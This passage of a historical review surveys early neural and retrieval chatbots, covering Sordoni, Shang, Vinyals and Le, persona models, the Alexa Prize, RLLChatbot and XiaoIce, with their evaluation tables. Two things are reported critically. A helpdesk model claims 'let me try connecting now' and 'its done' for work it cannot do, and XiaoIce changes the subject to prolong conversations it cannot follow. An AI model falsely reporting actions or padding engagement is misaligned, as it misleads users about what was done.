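| Network and word matches | Retrieval | 5.3 |
| Network and word matches | Retrieval and word matches | 2.3 |
| Network and word matches | Translation | 3.1 |
| Network and word matches | Translation and word matches | 1.5 |
| Human reply | Translation and word matches | 13.6 |

The networks helped, but human replies beat the improved translation system by a margin nine times as large as the best network's. The comparison is slightly unfair to the network, because two systems that rank the same list often choose the same reply, and Sordoni and colleagues counted these cases as draws.

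For retrieval, using the earlier turns in any form mattered more than using a network. Retrieval scored 1.51 on BLEU, 3.41 with counts of word matches added, and 4.24 with the network added as well, so the counts produced about 70% of the gain. For translation, the corresponding scores were 3.60, 3.98 and 4.44, so the network produced more than half of the gain. BLEU is a doubtful measure here, because Liu and colleagues later found that it correlated only weakly with human judgments of Twitter replies and not at all with judgments of Ubuntu chats. But Sordoni and colleagues compared each reply with three or four acceptable ones on average, and in all seven of their human comparisons the judges preferred the system with the higher BLEU score.

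In one example, the system's reply draws on an earlier turn. The conversation starts with a question about a book, and the other person answers that "its good" but that they are bored and only halfway through. The system replies, "that's good! i have the book but i'm bored too." Before this reply, the word "book" appears only in the opening question.

In another example, a user says they are "good, but angry". The other person is sorry to hear it and hopes it dies down. The system, speaking for the angry user, replies, "i hope so too, i'm not angry!!" The system was given the earlier turn and reused the word "angry" from it, but contradicted it. Sordoni and colleagues explained that their model had no mechanism for keeping a speaker's attitude consistent, and noticed that longer replies contradicted themselves or the context more often.

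### Neural networks against retrieval on Weibo

Shang and colleagues did let their networks write the replies. They trained them on 4.4 million pairs of a Weibo post and a comment, with about 20 comments per post, and tested three encoders. The plain one passed its final hidden state to the decoder, as Sutskever and colleagues' had. Another used *attention*, which keeps the hidden state from every word of the post and computes a new weighted average of them for each word of the reply:

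*c<sub>t</sub>* = *α*<sub>*t*1</sub>*h*<sub>1</sub> + *α*<sub>*t*2</sub>*h*<sub>2</sub> + …

Here *α<sub>tj</sub>* is the weight of the post's *j*th word when the decoder produces the *t*th word of the reply. The decoder can thus focus on one part of the post at a time, and the post doesn't have to fit into one hidden state. The hybrid encoder combined this average with the plain encoder's final state.

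The retrieval system used for comparison applied Ji and colleagues' method to the same 4.4 million pairs, with 14 measures of how well a comment fitted a post. Five experienced Weibo users rated the replies to 110 new posts. They rated a reply "suitable" if it was clearly natural and appropriate, "neutral" if it was generic or fitted only in a particular situation, and "unsuitable" if it was hard to imagine the reply fitting at all.

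| Method | Suitable | Neutral | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain encoder | 34.0% | 28.9% | 37.1% |
| Attention | 36.0% | 34.5% | 29.5% |
| Hybrid | 39.3% | 37.1% | 23.6% |
| Retrieval | 29.8% | 38.7% | 31.5% |
| Translation | 5.6% | 20.0% | 74.4% |

This is the best evidence for neural generation among the three papers, because the retrieval system used the same data and was carefully tuned. The hybrid clearly beat it. The plain encoder produced more suitable replies than retrieval but also more unsuitable ones, and the overall difference could easily have been due to chance. The advantage of generation therefore depended on how the network represented the message.

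Shang and colleagues used the translation software with its default settings, which Ritter and colleagues had abandoned, so its very poor score doesn't contradict Ritter and colleagues' results.

The abstract of Shang and colleagues' paper reports appropriate replies to over 75% of posts, but that figure includes replies rated neutral. In one of the paper's examples, somebody complains that Italy always has eight players in its own penalty area. The reply "Unbelievable!" is rated neutral because it would fit many other posts. If neutral replies don't count as appropriate, the best network succeeded 39% of the time.

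The networks also avoided a typical retrieval error, which was to return replies containing details that didn't fit the conversation. When a user wrote that the weather was right for an outing with some cute guys, the retrieval system returned a comment addressed to someone named WenShan. The hybrid network replied that the weather was very nice. Shang and colleagues noticed that their networks tended to give general replies and rarely produced names or dates, which partly explains why they got fewer details wrong.

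Shang and colleagues also had the hybrid network generate several replies to a post in which a user announced their first day as a vegetarian. One reply was advice to eat well to have the energy to diet. Another was an invitation to follow the writer on Weibo if the user wanted to be healthy and live long. The researchers had tried to filter out advertisements, but the network had evidently learned from some that remained.

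Each test consisted of one post and one reply, so neither the networks nor the retrieval system received a second message from the same user.

### A helpdesk and 62 million lines of film dialogue

Vinyals and Le trained their helpdesk model on about 30 million words of chat logs, from conversations that were typically 400 words long, and their film model on 62 million sentences of subtitles. The subtitles did not indicate who was speaking, so Vinyals and Le treated each sentence as a reply to the one before it, although the same character often said both.

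The helpdesk model had a perplexity of 8, compared with 18 for an *n-gram model*, which predicts each word from the few words before it. The subtitle model had a perplexity of 17, compared with 28 for an n-gram model that used the previous four words. For a ten-word sentence of average difficulty, the helpdesk model therefore assigned the actual words a probability over 3,000 times higher than the n-gram model did, and the subtitle model about 150 times higher.

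These results support the argument about sparsity. Five-word sequences are already too varied to count reliably, and a model restricted to the four previous words soon can't use any of the message it is answering. But the subtitle model learned to predict a sentence from only the sentence before it, so its low perplexity is not evidence that it could follow a long conversation.

The helpdesk transcripts do show longer conversations. In one, a user reports that the browser keeps crashing and, when asked which operating system they use, answers "linux". The model's next message makes little sense, and the one after that is a question about whether the machine runs Windows. The model then replies that the machine has Linux, but immediately adds, "is it windows xp or windows 7?" The user repeats, "i am using linux", and the model soon gives commands that do suit Linux.

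The model evidently had access to the word "linux", since it used the word between its two questions about Windows, but it had no operating-system slot in which Linux would rule out Windows. Both questions are common at a helpdesk, so they probably remained likely continuations. The user's repetition may have corrected the error, but one transcript isn't enough to show this, because the model might have produced the same commands without it.

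Later in that chat, the model writes "let me try connecting now" and then "its done", although it has no way to connect to anyone's computer. It learned such sentences from chats in which helpdesk staff actually did the work.

The film model could answer many questions that did not appear in its training data. It answered that a cat has a tail, can't fly and has "four, i think" legs. It also answered that a spider has three legs and that ten minus two is "seventy - two". In a longer exchange, a user repeatedly asked it to define morality. The model answered, "i 'm not ashamed of being a philosopher!", later "i 'm not a moralist", and eventually that it was not in the mood for a philosophical debate. Each reply could follow some line in a film, but together the replies do not form a discussion.

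### Two hundred questions for Cleverbot

Vinyals and Le asked the film model and Cleverbot the same 200 questions. For each question, four human judges chose the better answer or declared a tie, and a result counted if at least three of them agreed.

| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| Judges preferred the neural model | 97 |
| Judges preferred Cleverbot | 60 |
| Tie | 20 |
| Judges disagreed | 23 |

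The neural model won 62% of the 157 questions with a clear winner, which is unlikely to be chance. It often won because Cleverbot's reply had nothing to do with the question. When asked whether the sky is blue or black, Cleverbot replied, "I am 200 years old", and the neural model replied, "blue". But Cleverbot's stored sentences sometimes contained better information. It replied that there were two Skywalkers in *Star Wars*. When asked how many legs a centipede has, it gave a range of thirty to two hundred, while the neural model replied, "eight".

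Vinyals and Le selected the questions, which Lee, Lim and Sedoc describe as hand-crafted, single-turn prompts in *An Evaluation Protocol for Generative Conversational Systems* (2020). Lee and colleagues found them more useful for telling chatbots apart than random tweets or film lines, so they were a reasonable test of single answers. But the test could not show whether either program would remember an answer, return to a topic or accept a correction. Cleverbot also lacked the earlier turns it normally uses to guide its search.

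Lee and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.6 between ratings of single replies and ratings of whole conversations. Squaring this gives 0.36, so ratings of single replies account for about a third of the variation in ratings of conversations. A win on single replies is therefore encouraging, but a chatbot could easily be rated well for its replies and poorly for its conversation. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) instead relied mainly on judges who compared complete dialogues.

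Google did not release the model, so nobody outside the company could repeat the comparison exactly. Sedoc, Ippolito and colleagues (2019), in *ChatEval*, trained some versions themselves and found others online, but human judges rated none of them as highly as the original. Most later papers therefore measured progress against weaker copies.

### What the papers left untested

Vinyals and Le write in their abstract that their model converses well "despite optimizing the wrong objective function". The model is trained to predict the next sentence, whereas people talk to exchange information and pursue aims that may take many turns to achieve. Training gives no extra reward for a reply that prevents a misunderstanding five turns later.

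The film model also had no consistent personality. It said it was a lawyer when asked "what is your job?" and a doctor when asked "what do you do?" Cleverbot also contradicted itself on these questions, saying first that it worked in mental health and then that it had no job. The film model had learned from thousands of characters, and composing new sentences did not make it answer as a single character.

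None of the three papers compared a neural network with hand-written rules. Cleverbot, the supposedly rule-based chatbot that Vinyals and Le compared with their model, uses retrieval. The case against rules was therefore based on how much work they required, and rule-based chatbots were still doing well in competitions. Communications of the ACM's *Can Chatbots Think Before They Talk?* reported that chatbots by Bruce Wilcox, who organised his rules by topic, had won four of the previous six Loebner Prizes. Wilcox dismissed bots that only answered questions as "query responders". His own could stay on a topic, ask the user questions and volunteer information, but these abilities would not earn credit in a test of 200 separate questions.

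A neural network can combine what it learned from many conversations in a sentence that none of them contains, which Cleverbot's search could not do. Rollo Carpenter, Cleverbot's creator, told the same magazine that it was a mistake to think neural networks were fundamentally different from earlier methods, since they were "just another way to process data". He was right to the extent that both methods depend on what people have said before.

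Carpenter's company, Existor, was already trying this. In January 2016 it described a small network that it had trained on 7.5 million rows of Cleverbot's conversations, treating each conversation as a single sequence. In one test, a user correctly told the program that it was a recurrent neural network (RNN), and it replied "no i'm not", with "my name is cleverbot" as its second-ranked reply.

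## Early neural chatbots and their own failures in long conversation, 2015–2019

A neural network could write new replies instead of choosing stored ones, but it often wrote the same few. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a sequence-to-sequence model on film subtitles and found that four sentences made up 32% of its replies. Two of them were "I don't know what you are talking about" and "Oh my god". The subtitles were more varied, with only 0.45% of their sentences containing the words "I don't know".

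### Why the most probable reply is often generic

Suppose 1,000 people answer the question "What did you do last night?" Nearly all of them mention something specific, but their answers vary so much that the most common specific one, "I watched the match", comes up only ten times. "Not much" comes up 40 times. A program that picks the most probable reply will therefore choose "Not much", even though 96% of people said something else.

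When asked "How old are you?", Li and colleagues' network gave "I don't know" a score of −0.79 and "Twenty-five" a score of −1.64, where a score closer to zero means a more probable reply. Probability was divided among all the possible ages, so no single age was as probable as "I don't know."

Their remedy was to look for the reply with the highest *mutual information* with the message, which measures how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. This amounts to subtracting a penalty for replies that are common everywhere:

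score = log *P*(reply | message) − *λ* log *P*(reply)

The weight *λ* sets the size of the penalty. Suppose that "Not much" makes up one in 100 of all replies in the training data and "I watched the match" one in 10,000. With logarithms to base 10, the scores are:

| Reply | Probability after this message | Probability after any message | Score, *λ* = 0 | Score, *λ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not much" | 0.04 | 0.01 | −1.40 | −0.40 |
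| "I watched the match" | 0.01 | 0.0001 | −2.00 | 0.00 |

With these numbers, the specific reply wins whenever *λ* is above about 0.3.

The same idea can take another form, which uses the probability of the message given the reply:

score = (1 − *λ*) log *P*(reply | message) + *λ* log *P*(message | reply)

A reader could make a fair guess at the question from the reply "I watched the match", but not from "Not much", which could answer hundreds of questions. This version needs a second network that learns to predict messages from replies, and *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (2018) lists the time needed to train it among the method's drawbacks.

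Li and colleagues trained ordinary networks and applied the two formulas only when choosing a reply. The penalty for common replies also lowered the scores of ordinary grammatical phrasing, so they applied it only to the first few words. For the other formula, the program generated a long list of probable replies and then reordered it. Reordering could not help much if every reply on the list was generic, which probably explains why this formula did worse than the penalty on film dialogue.

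They measured variety by dividing the number of different words in all the replies by the total number of words, and did the same for pairs of adjacent words.

| Method | Twitter, words | Twitter, pairs | Films, words | Films, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable reply | 0.023 | 0.107 | 0.0056 | 0.0136 |
| Penalty for common replies | 0.033 | 0.175 | 0.0184 | 0.0660 |
| Reordering with a second network | 0.051 | 0.270 | 0.0103 | 0.0303 |
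| Ritter and colleagues' translation | 0.098 | 0.351 | – | – |

Human judges, whom Li and colleagues had told to favour specific replies, preferred the reordered replies to the ordinary network's by a modest margin. They preferred the reordered replies to the translation system's by more than twice that margin. The translation system's replies were the most varied of all, but clumsy or irrelevant replies can easily be varied too.

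Searching for the single most probable reply was part of the problem. Serban, Sordoni and colleagues (2015), in *Building End-To-End Dialogue Systems Using Generative Hierarchical Neural Network Models*, also found that most of their networks' most probable replies were generic. But when they drew each word at random according to its probability, the replies contained many words specific to the topic and often seemed to stay on it. In the example above, a random draw would avoid "Not much" 96% of the time. Li and colleagues objected that this only adds noise to an inadequate objective, and a random draw can pick a bad reply. Still, Serban and colleagues' result suggests that the networks had learned more about the topic than their most probable replies showed.

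Early neural chatbots gave generic replies that weren't relevant to what the user had said, as ELIZA had done. Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA's stock replies himself, including "Please go on", while the neural networks learned theirs from data.

Penalizing common replies made chatbots more likely to contradict themselves, because it favored specific answers, which can conflict with each other, over "I don't know". With the penalty, the top candidates for "How old are you?" included "Twenty-eight", "Five" and "Long".

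### A summary of each turn and a summary of the conversation

Serban and colleagues wanted a network that could follow a conversation over many turns. Their *hierarchical encoder* divides the reading between two networks. One reads the words of a single turn and condenses them into a list of numbers, *u<sub>m</sub>*. The other reads these lists in order and updates a summary of the conversation after each turn:

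*c<sub>m</sub>* = *f*(*c*<sub>*m*−1</sub>, *u<sub>m</sub>*)

A decoder then generates the next turn from *c<sub>m</sub>*. In a conversation of ten turns with ten words each, a plain encoder updates its hidden state about 100 times between the first word and the reply. The hierarchical encoder makes about 20 updates, ten within the first turn and ten across turns, so information from the first turn has fewer chances to be lost.

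Serban and colleagues tested the design on three-turn exchanges from film scripts, with about 196,000 for training. They also tried training the networks first on 5.5 million pairs of questions and answers from subtitles. The table gives perplexity, for which lower is better:

| Model | Film scripts only | Subtitles first |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 35.6 | 27.1 |
| Hierarchical | 36.6 | 27.1 |
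| Hierarchical, reading each turn in both directions | – | 26.8 |

The extra data lowered perplexity by about nine points, while the hierarchy alone brought no improvement. But the dialogues had only three turns, too short to show much benefit from an encoder designed for long conversations. Serban and colleagues expected a larger difference with longer dialogues and more data.

Serban, Sordoni and colleagues (2016) tried longer conversations in *A Hierarchical Latent Variable Encoder-Decoder Model for Generating Dialogues*, using Twitter exchanges that averaged about six turns. Their new model drew a random list of numbers before its decoder chose the words of each reply. These numbers were meant to determine things such as the reply's topic or mood. Judges saw a conversation and two possible next turns, and could pick one or decline to choose.

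| New model compared with | Preferred new / other, at least 20 words of context | Preferred new / other, at least 80 words of context |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 32.3% / 42.5% | 41.9% / 36.8% |
| Earlier hierarchical model | 42.0% / 31.9% | 41.5% / 29.4% |
| TF-IDF retrieval | 51.6% / 17.9% | 47.9% / 11.7% |

The plain network won with the shorter minimum context, which Serban and colleagues attributed to its safe, generic replies, which suit almost any conversation. With at least 80 words of context, the new model won narrowly. Its lead over the earlier hierarchical model was about the same in both conditions, so the random numbers don't seem to explain why it improved against the plain network with more context. The hierarchy may explain it, but the judges never compared the earlier hierarchical model with the plain network.

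The comparison with retrieval matters more for the argument of 2015. A generative model beat retrieval by a wide margin when the reply had to fit several earlier turns. None of the first papers had shown this for replies that a network wrote itself. However, TF-IDF was a weak baseline by 2016, and the judges rated a single next turn rather than a continuing conversation. The progress was in relevance, and the task did not test whether a model could notice or accept a correction.

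### Two bots in a loop

Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, showed that chatbots trained only on the next turn can get stuck repeating themselves. They let two copies of a chatbot that already used the mutual-information remedy talk to each other. In one conversation, a bot says it is going to the restroom, the other answers "See you later", and they exchange that phrase from then on. In another, a question about age leads to "I don't know what you are talking about". The other bot answers "You don't know what you are saying", and the two sentences alternate.

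Li and colleagues turned to *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries out actions and learns from a numerical reward. Here an action was a whole reply. The two bots talked for up to five turns, and an algorithm adjusted the network to make replies more probable if they led to high total rewards. The reward for each reply combined three measures:

*r* = 0.25*r*<sub>1</sub> + 0.25*r*<sub>2</sub> + 0.5*r*<sub>3</sub>

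The first reward, *r*<sub>1</sub>, measured ease of answering. It was higher when the bot's reply was unlikely to provoke one of eight dull responses, such as "I have no idea". The second, *r*<sub>2</sub>, encouraged the bot to add something new. It was the negative logarithm of the similarity between a bot's reply and its own previous one, so a similarity of 0.9 gave a reward of about 0.1 and a similarity of 0.1 gave about 2.3. The third, *r*<sub>3</sub>, used mutual information to keep replies grammatical and connected to the preceding turns, since a bot could otherwise earn rewards with replies that were new but made no sense.

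Li and colleagues measured the length of a conversation by counting turns until a bot gave a dull response or largely repeated itself. They ran 1,000 conversations with each method and limited each one to fewer than eight turns.

| Method | Average number of turns |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sequence-to-sequence model | 2.68 |
| Mutual information | 3.40 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.48 |

This is a gain of two thirds over the ordinary model, though the test penalised much the same behaviour as the rewards used in training. Human judgements provide more independent evidence. Judges compared 200 pairs of five-turn conversations and preferred the reinforcement learning model in 72% of cases and the mutual information model in 12%. For single replies, the split was only 40% to 36%. A test of separate questions, like the one Vinyals and Le gave Cleverbot, would therefore have missed most of the improvement.

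Some of the gain came from ending turns with a question, a tactic that DOCTOR also used. Li and colleagues noticed that the new bot tended to do this. When asked its age, for example, it replied, "I'm 16, why are you asking?"

The bots also fell into longer loops. In one, a bot gives its name as Daniel, the other asks how old it is, and the first answers "Twelve" and asks for a name in return. The other bot also gives its name as Daniel and its age as twelve, so the cycle never ends. The program used only the previous two turns as input and penalised a bot only for resembling its own last turn, so it could not detect a three-turn cycle. *Towards Explainable and Controllable Open Domain Dialogue Generation with Dialogue Acts* (2018) describes a later system that trained on simulated conversations of up to 20 turns and stopped them when it detected a loop. It compared only turns that were next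 to each other or two apart, so it would probably have missed this loop too.

These loops resemble the rigidity of earlier scripted chatbots. The neural bots had no script, but they still followed a fixed path that they could not leave.

### One speaker instead of thousands

Vinyals and Le's model trained on film subtitles had given both lawyer and doctor as its job. In *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2016) found the same problem in a network trained on 25 million snippets of Twitter conversation. It answered Los Angeles when asked where it lived, Madrid when asked for the city and England when asked for the country. Each answer was something like the most popular one among all the speakers in the data.

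Li and colleagues gave each of 74,003 Twitter users a list of numbers, which the network learned during training and fed into the decoder at every word. Users who wrote similar things ended up with similar numbers. If one user who sounded British had said they lived in the UK, the network could give the same answer for another British-sounding user who had never mentioned it. A retrieval chatbot restricted to one person's lines could answer a question only if that person had already answered it.

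To test consistency, Li and colleagues wrote 24 pairs of related questions, such as which country and which city the speaker lived in, and collected answers from 20 simulated users. Excluding ties, the new model was judged at least somewhat more consistent than the old one in 56.7% of cases. Judges found it clearly more consistent in 6.1%, against 1.6% for the old model. One simulated user said it lived in Jakarta and in Indonesia but came from England, and that it had studied both business and psychology. The numbers representing each speaker made some answers more likely, but they did not record what the chatbot had already said.

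Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018), in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, represented the facts about a speaker as written sentences instead. They paid people online to write 1,155 short profiles, with sentences such as "I am a vegetarian" and "I like swimming". Other people then chatted in pairs to get to know each other, each taking on a profile. The resulting dataset, Persona-Chat, has 10,907 conversations of about 15 turns each.

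A chatbot could now look up its profile while composing a reply, using attention to give more weight to the relevant sentences. This lowered the generative model's perplexity from 38.1 to 34.5. But Zhang and colleagues also had people rewrite the profiles, so that "I like basketball" might become "I am a big fan of Michael Jordan". With the rewritten profiles, perplexity was 38.2, no better than with no profile. The generative model evidently relied more on shared words than on what the profile implied about the speaker.

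People then chatted with each model, 100 conversations per model, and rated it from 1 to 5:

| Partner | Fluency | Engagingness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.31 | 4.25 | 4.36 |
| Retrieval with profile | 3.97 | 3.50 | 3.44 |
| Retrieval without profile | 3.81 | 3.88 | 3.36 |
| Generation with profile | 3.08 | 3.13 | 3.14 |
| Generation without profile | 3.17 | 3.18 | 2.98 |
| Generation from film subtitles (2009 set) | 2.25 | 2.12 | 1.96 |

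Retrieval scored higher than generation on every measure, with a clear lead in fluency. This is serious evidence against the case made in 2015, because it comes from whole conversations and both kinds of model were trained on the same data. However, the stored replies suited the task unusually well, since people had written them while getting to know a stranger.

The profiles raised consistency ratings by only 0.16 for generation and 0.08 for retrieval, and the ratings varied so much that both differences could be chance. The profiles did have some effect. When people saw two profiles after a chat, they picked the generative model's own 72% of the time if it had used its profile, compared with 51% if it hadn't. Training on suitable conversations made much more difference to the ratings. A chatbot could still contradict its profile. One retrieval model whose profile included "I have two cats"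 began a chat by saying that it had no pets.

Earlier chatbots also struggled to stay consistent and relevant. A profile gives a chatbot a few claims about itself in advance, but to stay consistent about anything else it makes up, such as a cat's name, the chatbot has to draw on earlier turns.

### Whether the networks used the earlier turns

Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019), in *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, tested how much networks relied on earlier turns. They trained networks on normal conversations, then removed earlier turns, reordered them or scrambled their words, and measured how much worse the networks predicted the real next turn. If destroying some information made no difference, the network had probably not been using it.

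They tested LSTMs, like those in the first neural chatbots, and a *transformer*, a newer design that relies on attention instead of updating a hidden state word by word. The table shows perplexity on everyday conversations that averaged about eight turns, and how much each change raised it:

| Change to the earlier turns | Plain LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9 | 28.7 |
| Removed the first turn | +0.13 | +0.27 |
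| Removed the latest turn | +5.08 | +2.43 |
| Kept only the latest turn | +1.70 | +3.28 |
| Reversed the order of the turns | +4.04 | +1.25 |
| Shuffled the words within each turn | +3.37 | +0.15 |

The first turn hardly mattered. An increase of 0.13 is equivalent to one word in about 580 becoming ten times less probable while the rest stay the same. Ignoring the first turn is often harmless because many first turns are greetings, but a chatbot that does so will also miss a name or a problem that the user mentions there.

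The transformer predicted replies best, but changing the word order of the conversation barely affected its performance. On Persona-Chat, shuffling or reversing the words in every turn changed its perplexity by at most 0.01. Lower perplexity therefore did not mean that a model made better use of the conversation. The transformer was very small because a larger one had memorised too much of the training data, so the result may not apply to bigger models.

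The networks could use earlier turns when the task required it. In one dataset, two people have to work out which friend they have in common, so clues accumulate over the conversation. Keeping only the latest turn raised the transformer's perplexity on this dataset from 10.6 to about 31. Casual conversation seldom has such clues, and Wallace had thought most of it was stateless. A network trained on it therefore gets few examples in which an early turn improves its prediction.

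Sankar and colleagues' results mainly concern relevance, but they also matter for corrections, because a network that ignores word order cannot distinguish "Melbourne, not Sydney" from "Sydney, not Melbourne".

### Very little work on corrections

None of these experiments measured whether a chatbot replied properly after a user corrected it. *A Survey of Natural Language Generation Techniques* (2019) listed wider context, personality and generic replies as the main areas for further research, and did not include corrections among them.

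Zhang and colleagues' sample chats suggest what a test would have found. One user mentions being an author, and a few words later the generative model asks what the user does. "I just told you," the user replies. The model then says that it is allergic to pets and, in its next turn, that it has a cat. When the user points out the contradiction, it answers, "I do not have any animals," which fits the allergy but contradicts its claim to have a cat. A retrieval model that used film lines did worse. It repeated a line about steak, and when the user complained about the repetition, it replied, "Dynamic structure can absorb shock."

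Some researchers studied what users say when a reply goes wrong, but as training data. *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (2016) describes a chatbot that learned from a partner's comments on its answers, including in a simulator. In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) built a retrieval chatbot that estimated how satisfied the user was. They found satisfaction hard to judge from the chatbot's own reply and much easier to judge from the user's next turn, such as "What are you talking about?" Schegloff's third-position repair depends on the next turn in the same way.

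When the estimate fell too low, the chatbot apologised and asked what it should have said instead. In a sample of 200 answers, 53% were replies it could have used word for word, such as "my favorite food is pizza". The chatbot saved the answer for later training, which improved its later conversations, but it then erased its record of the current conversation and asked the user for a new topic.

*Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022) describes a later system that let the conversation continue. If a user said a better internet search would have helped and typed one in, the chatbot had to use that search for its next reply.

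## Hybrid and large neural chatbots in extended conversation, 2017–2022

Most of the experiments up to 2019 judged single replies or short exchanges. Meanwhile, Microsoft and Amazon were letting millions of people talk to chatbots for as long as they liked. Many of these chatbots combined hand-written rules, retrieval and neural networks.

### The Alexa Prize

In September 2016 Amazon announced the Alexa Prize, a yearly competition in which university teams built "socialbots" for its voice assistant, Alexa, to discuss popular topics such as sport, politics and technology. To win the grand prize, a socialbot had to converse coherently and engagingly for 20 minutes and earn a rating of at least 4 out of 5, according to *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations* (2020). In *Conversational AI* (2018), Amazon's account of the first year, Ram, Prasad and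 colleagues expected this to take several years.

Anyone who said "Alexa, let's chat" reached a randomly chosen socialbot and could stop at any time. Alexa then asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how they felt about speaking with that socialbot again. Between May and November 2017, people talked to the socialbots for over 40,000 hours. *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018) counts over a million conversations, averaging roughly two and a half minutes each. *Athena 2.0* (2021) reports that many people started the service by accident and left after a turn or two, so this average makes the socialbots look worse than they were. Only about 20% of the users of Athena, a later entrant, left a rating.

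Three independent judges decided the 2017 final. The winner, Sounding Board, averaged a score of 3.17 and a conversation length of 10 minutes 22 seconds, according to *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020). That is about half the target time, even though the judges had agreed in advance to hold a conversation. *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018) reports that eight socialbots took part in 2018. The grand prize was still on offer on the same terms in 2021.

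Many of the 2017 teams built separate modules for news, facts, question answering and weather, and used a dialogue manager to rank the modules' replies. This design resembles Weizenbaum's plan for a hospital with specialist scripts, except that several modules could answer at once.

### Why one team kept A.L.I.C.E.

The RLLChatbot, built at McGill University, used a similar design in another 2017 contest, ConvAI, in which people and chatbots chatted by text about a paragraph from an article. *The RLLChatbot* (Gontier, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) describes nine programs that could each propose a reply. A neural network scored the proposals, and hand-written rules determined the final choice.

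Two of the nine were neural networks for general conversation. Both used Serban and colleagues' hierarchical design. The team trained one on about a million Twitter conversations and the other on about four million from Reddit. Their replies were often short, generic and off topic. When a user objected that the article was not about Tibetans and asked what it was about, one network generated "I'm a man" as a possible reply. The training data also contained hate speech. The team therefore included A.L.I.C.E. to keep casual conversation going when the other programs had nothing suitable.

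After the contest, the team paid people to chat with the system and choose among the proposals themselves. They usually had eight to choose from.

| Program | Method | Chosen when available |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted answers to common questions | Rules | 37% |
| Remarks about names in the article | Rules | 31% |
| Answers found in the article | Retrieval | 22% |
| A.L.I.C.E. | Rules | 22% |
| Questions about the article | Generation | 14% |
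| Fun facts | Retrieval | 10% |
| Reddit conversation network | Generation | 5% |
| Twitter conversation network | Generation | 5% |
| Topic of the article | Retrieval | 5% |

If people had chosen at random among eight proposals, each program would have won 12.5% of the time. A.L.I.C.E. won clearly more often than this, and the two conversation networks won clearly less often. The figure for remarks about names is inflated, because at the start of each chat these remarks competed only with the generated questions.

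A.L.I.C.E. was a better fallback than the networks, but it wasn't good at following the conversation. When one user asked to hear more about the article, it replied "how much fun it is talking with you", and the user answered, "lol ok not much apparently."

Hand-written rules also helped the RLLChatbot choose between proposed replies, but only while the team had little training data. The scoring network from the contest picked the same reply as the person 20% of the time on its own and 29% with the rules. A new network, trained on about 8,000 of the recorded choices, matched the person's choice 39% of the time on its own and 37% with the rules.

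### XiaoIce's 23 turns

Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China in 2014 as a companion that people could talk to every day. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports 660 million users and an average of 23 turns per session. Its sample conversations count a user's message and XiaoIce's reply as one turn, so an average session probably had about 46 messages. XiaoIce relied mainly on retrieval, so it is the best counterexample to the claim that the older methods could not sustain a conversation.

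It produced a reply in four steps:

1. **Rewriting the message.** XiaoIce replaced pronouns with names and completed unfinished sentences. In a conversation about the singer Ashin, "I don't like him" became "I don't like Ashin". This gave the retrieval system the words it needed to search for.
2. **Choosing a skill.** XiaoIce had a general chat system and more than 230 skills, such as recommending films or comforting a sad user. Learned programs triggered some skills, and hand-written keyword rules triggered others.
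3. **Collecting candidates.** For general chat, it retrieved up to 400 replies from stored conversations. A sequence-to-sequence model generated up to 20 more, which helped with topics that the store covered poorly. It also searched sentences from lectures and news articles.
4. **Ranking them.** XiaoIce favoured replies that suited the conversation and its character, an 18-year-old girl.

By May 2018, XiaoIce had recorded over 30 billion exchanges with its users, and 70% of its replies came from its past conversations. Microsoft filtered the stored conversations to fit XiaoIce's character, which reduced the problem that had led Joan to give her age as 26 and then as 9,432. When a user asked XiaoIce whether it had also been 18 last year, it replied that it had made a wish to stay 18 forever.

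XiaoIce also had a *topic manager*, which changed the subject when the program could not find a good reply or when the user sent bland messages such as "OK" and "go on". In a one-month test, the topic manager added half a turn to the average session. People change the subject for the same reasons, but changing the subject also let XiaoIce prolong conversations it could not follow, much as DOCTOR did.

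Zhou and colleagues knew that a chatbot could inflate its turn count, for example by repeatedly asking what the user meant. They argued that users would not come back to such a chatbot, so they averaged the number of turns over one to six months. Averaging over months makes the figure better evidence that people enjoyed talking to XiaoIce, but it doesn't show whether XiaoIce's replies made sense or used what people had told it.

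Turns per session also did not reflect a change that Zhou and colleagues considered very important, the addition of a module that identified the user's feelings, opinions and interests. When they tested it on Weibo, active users rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months, but turns per session did not change significantly.

The average may also be far from typical. According to *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018), the longest session in China had 7,151 turns and lasted over 29 hours. That is as many turns as 311 average sessions, so a small group of devoted users could raise the average considerably.

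### Transformers and more training data

The neural networks in these hybrids still relied on a hidden state. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, instead uses attention to compare every word of its input with every other, in several layers. Information from "Canberra" can therefore reach "Melbourne" five turns later without passing through all the words between them.

However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the input's length. Transformers read text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. An input of 128 tokens requires 128² = 16,384 comparisons in each layer, and an input of 1,024 tokens requires 64 times as many. Xu, Szlam and Weston explain in *Beyond Goldfish Memory* (2021) that developers kept inputs short for this reason. The best-known chatbots of 2020, Google's Meena and Facebook's BlenderBot, could each read only 128 tokens of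 context.

Meena and BlenderBot both learned from far more conversation than earlier neural chatbots had. Google trained Meena on 867 million pairs of a context and a reply from social media, with up to seven turns in each context. Facebook used *pretraining*, in which a network learns from a very large general collection before learning from a smaller, more suitable one. It pretrained BlenderBot on 1.5 billion Reddit comments, then trained it on conversations that paid workers had written to show personality, knowledge and empathy, including a version of Persona-Chat.

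### Meena against rules and retrieval

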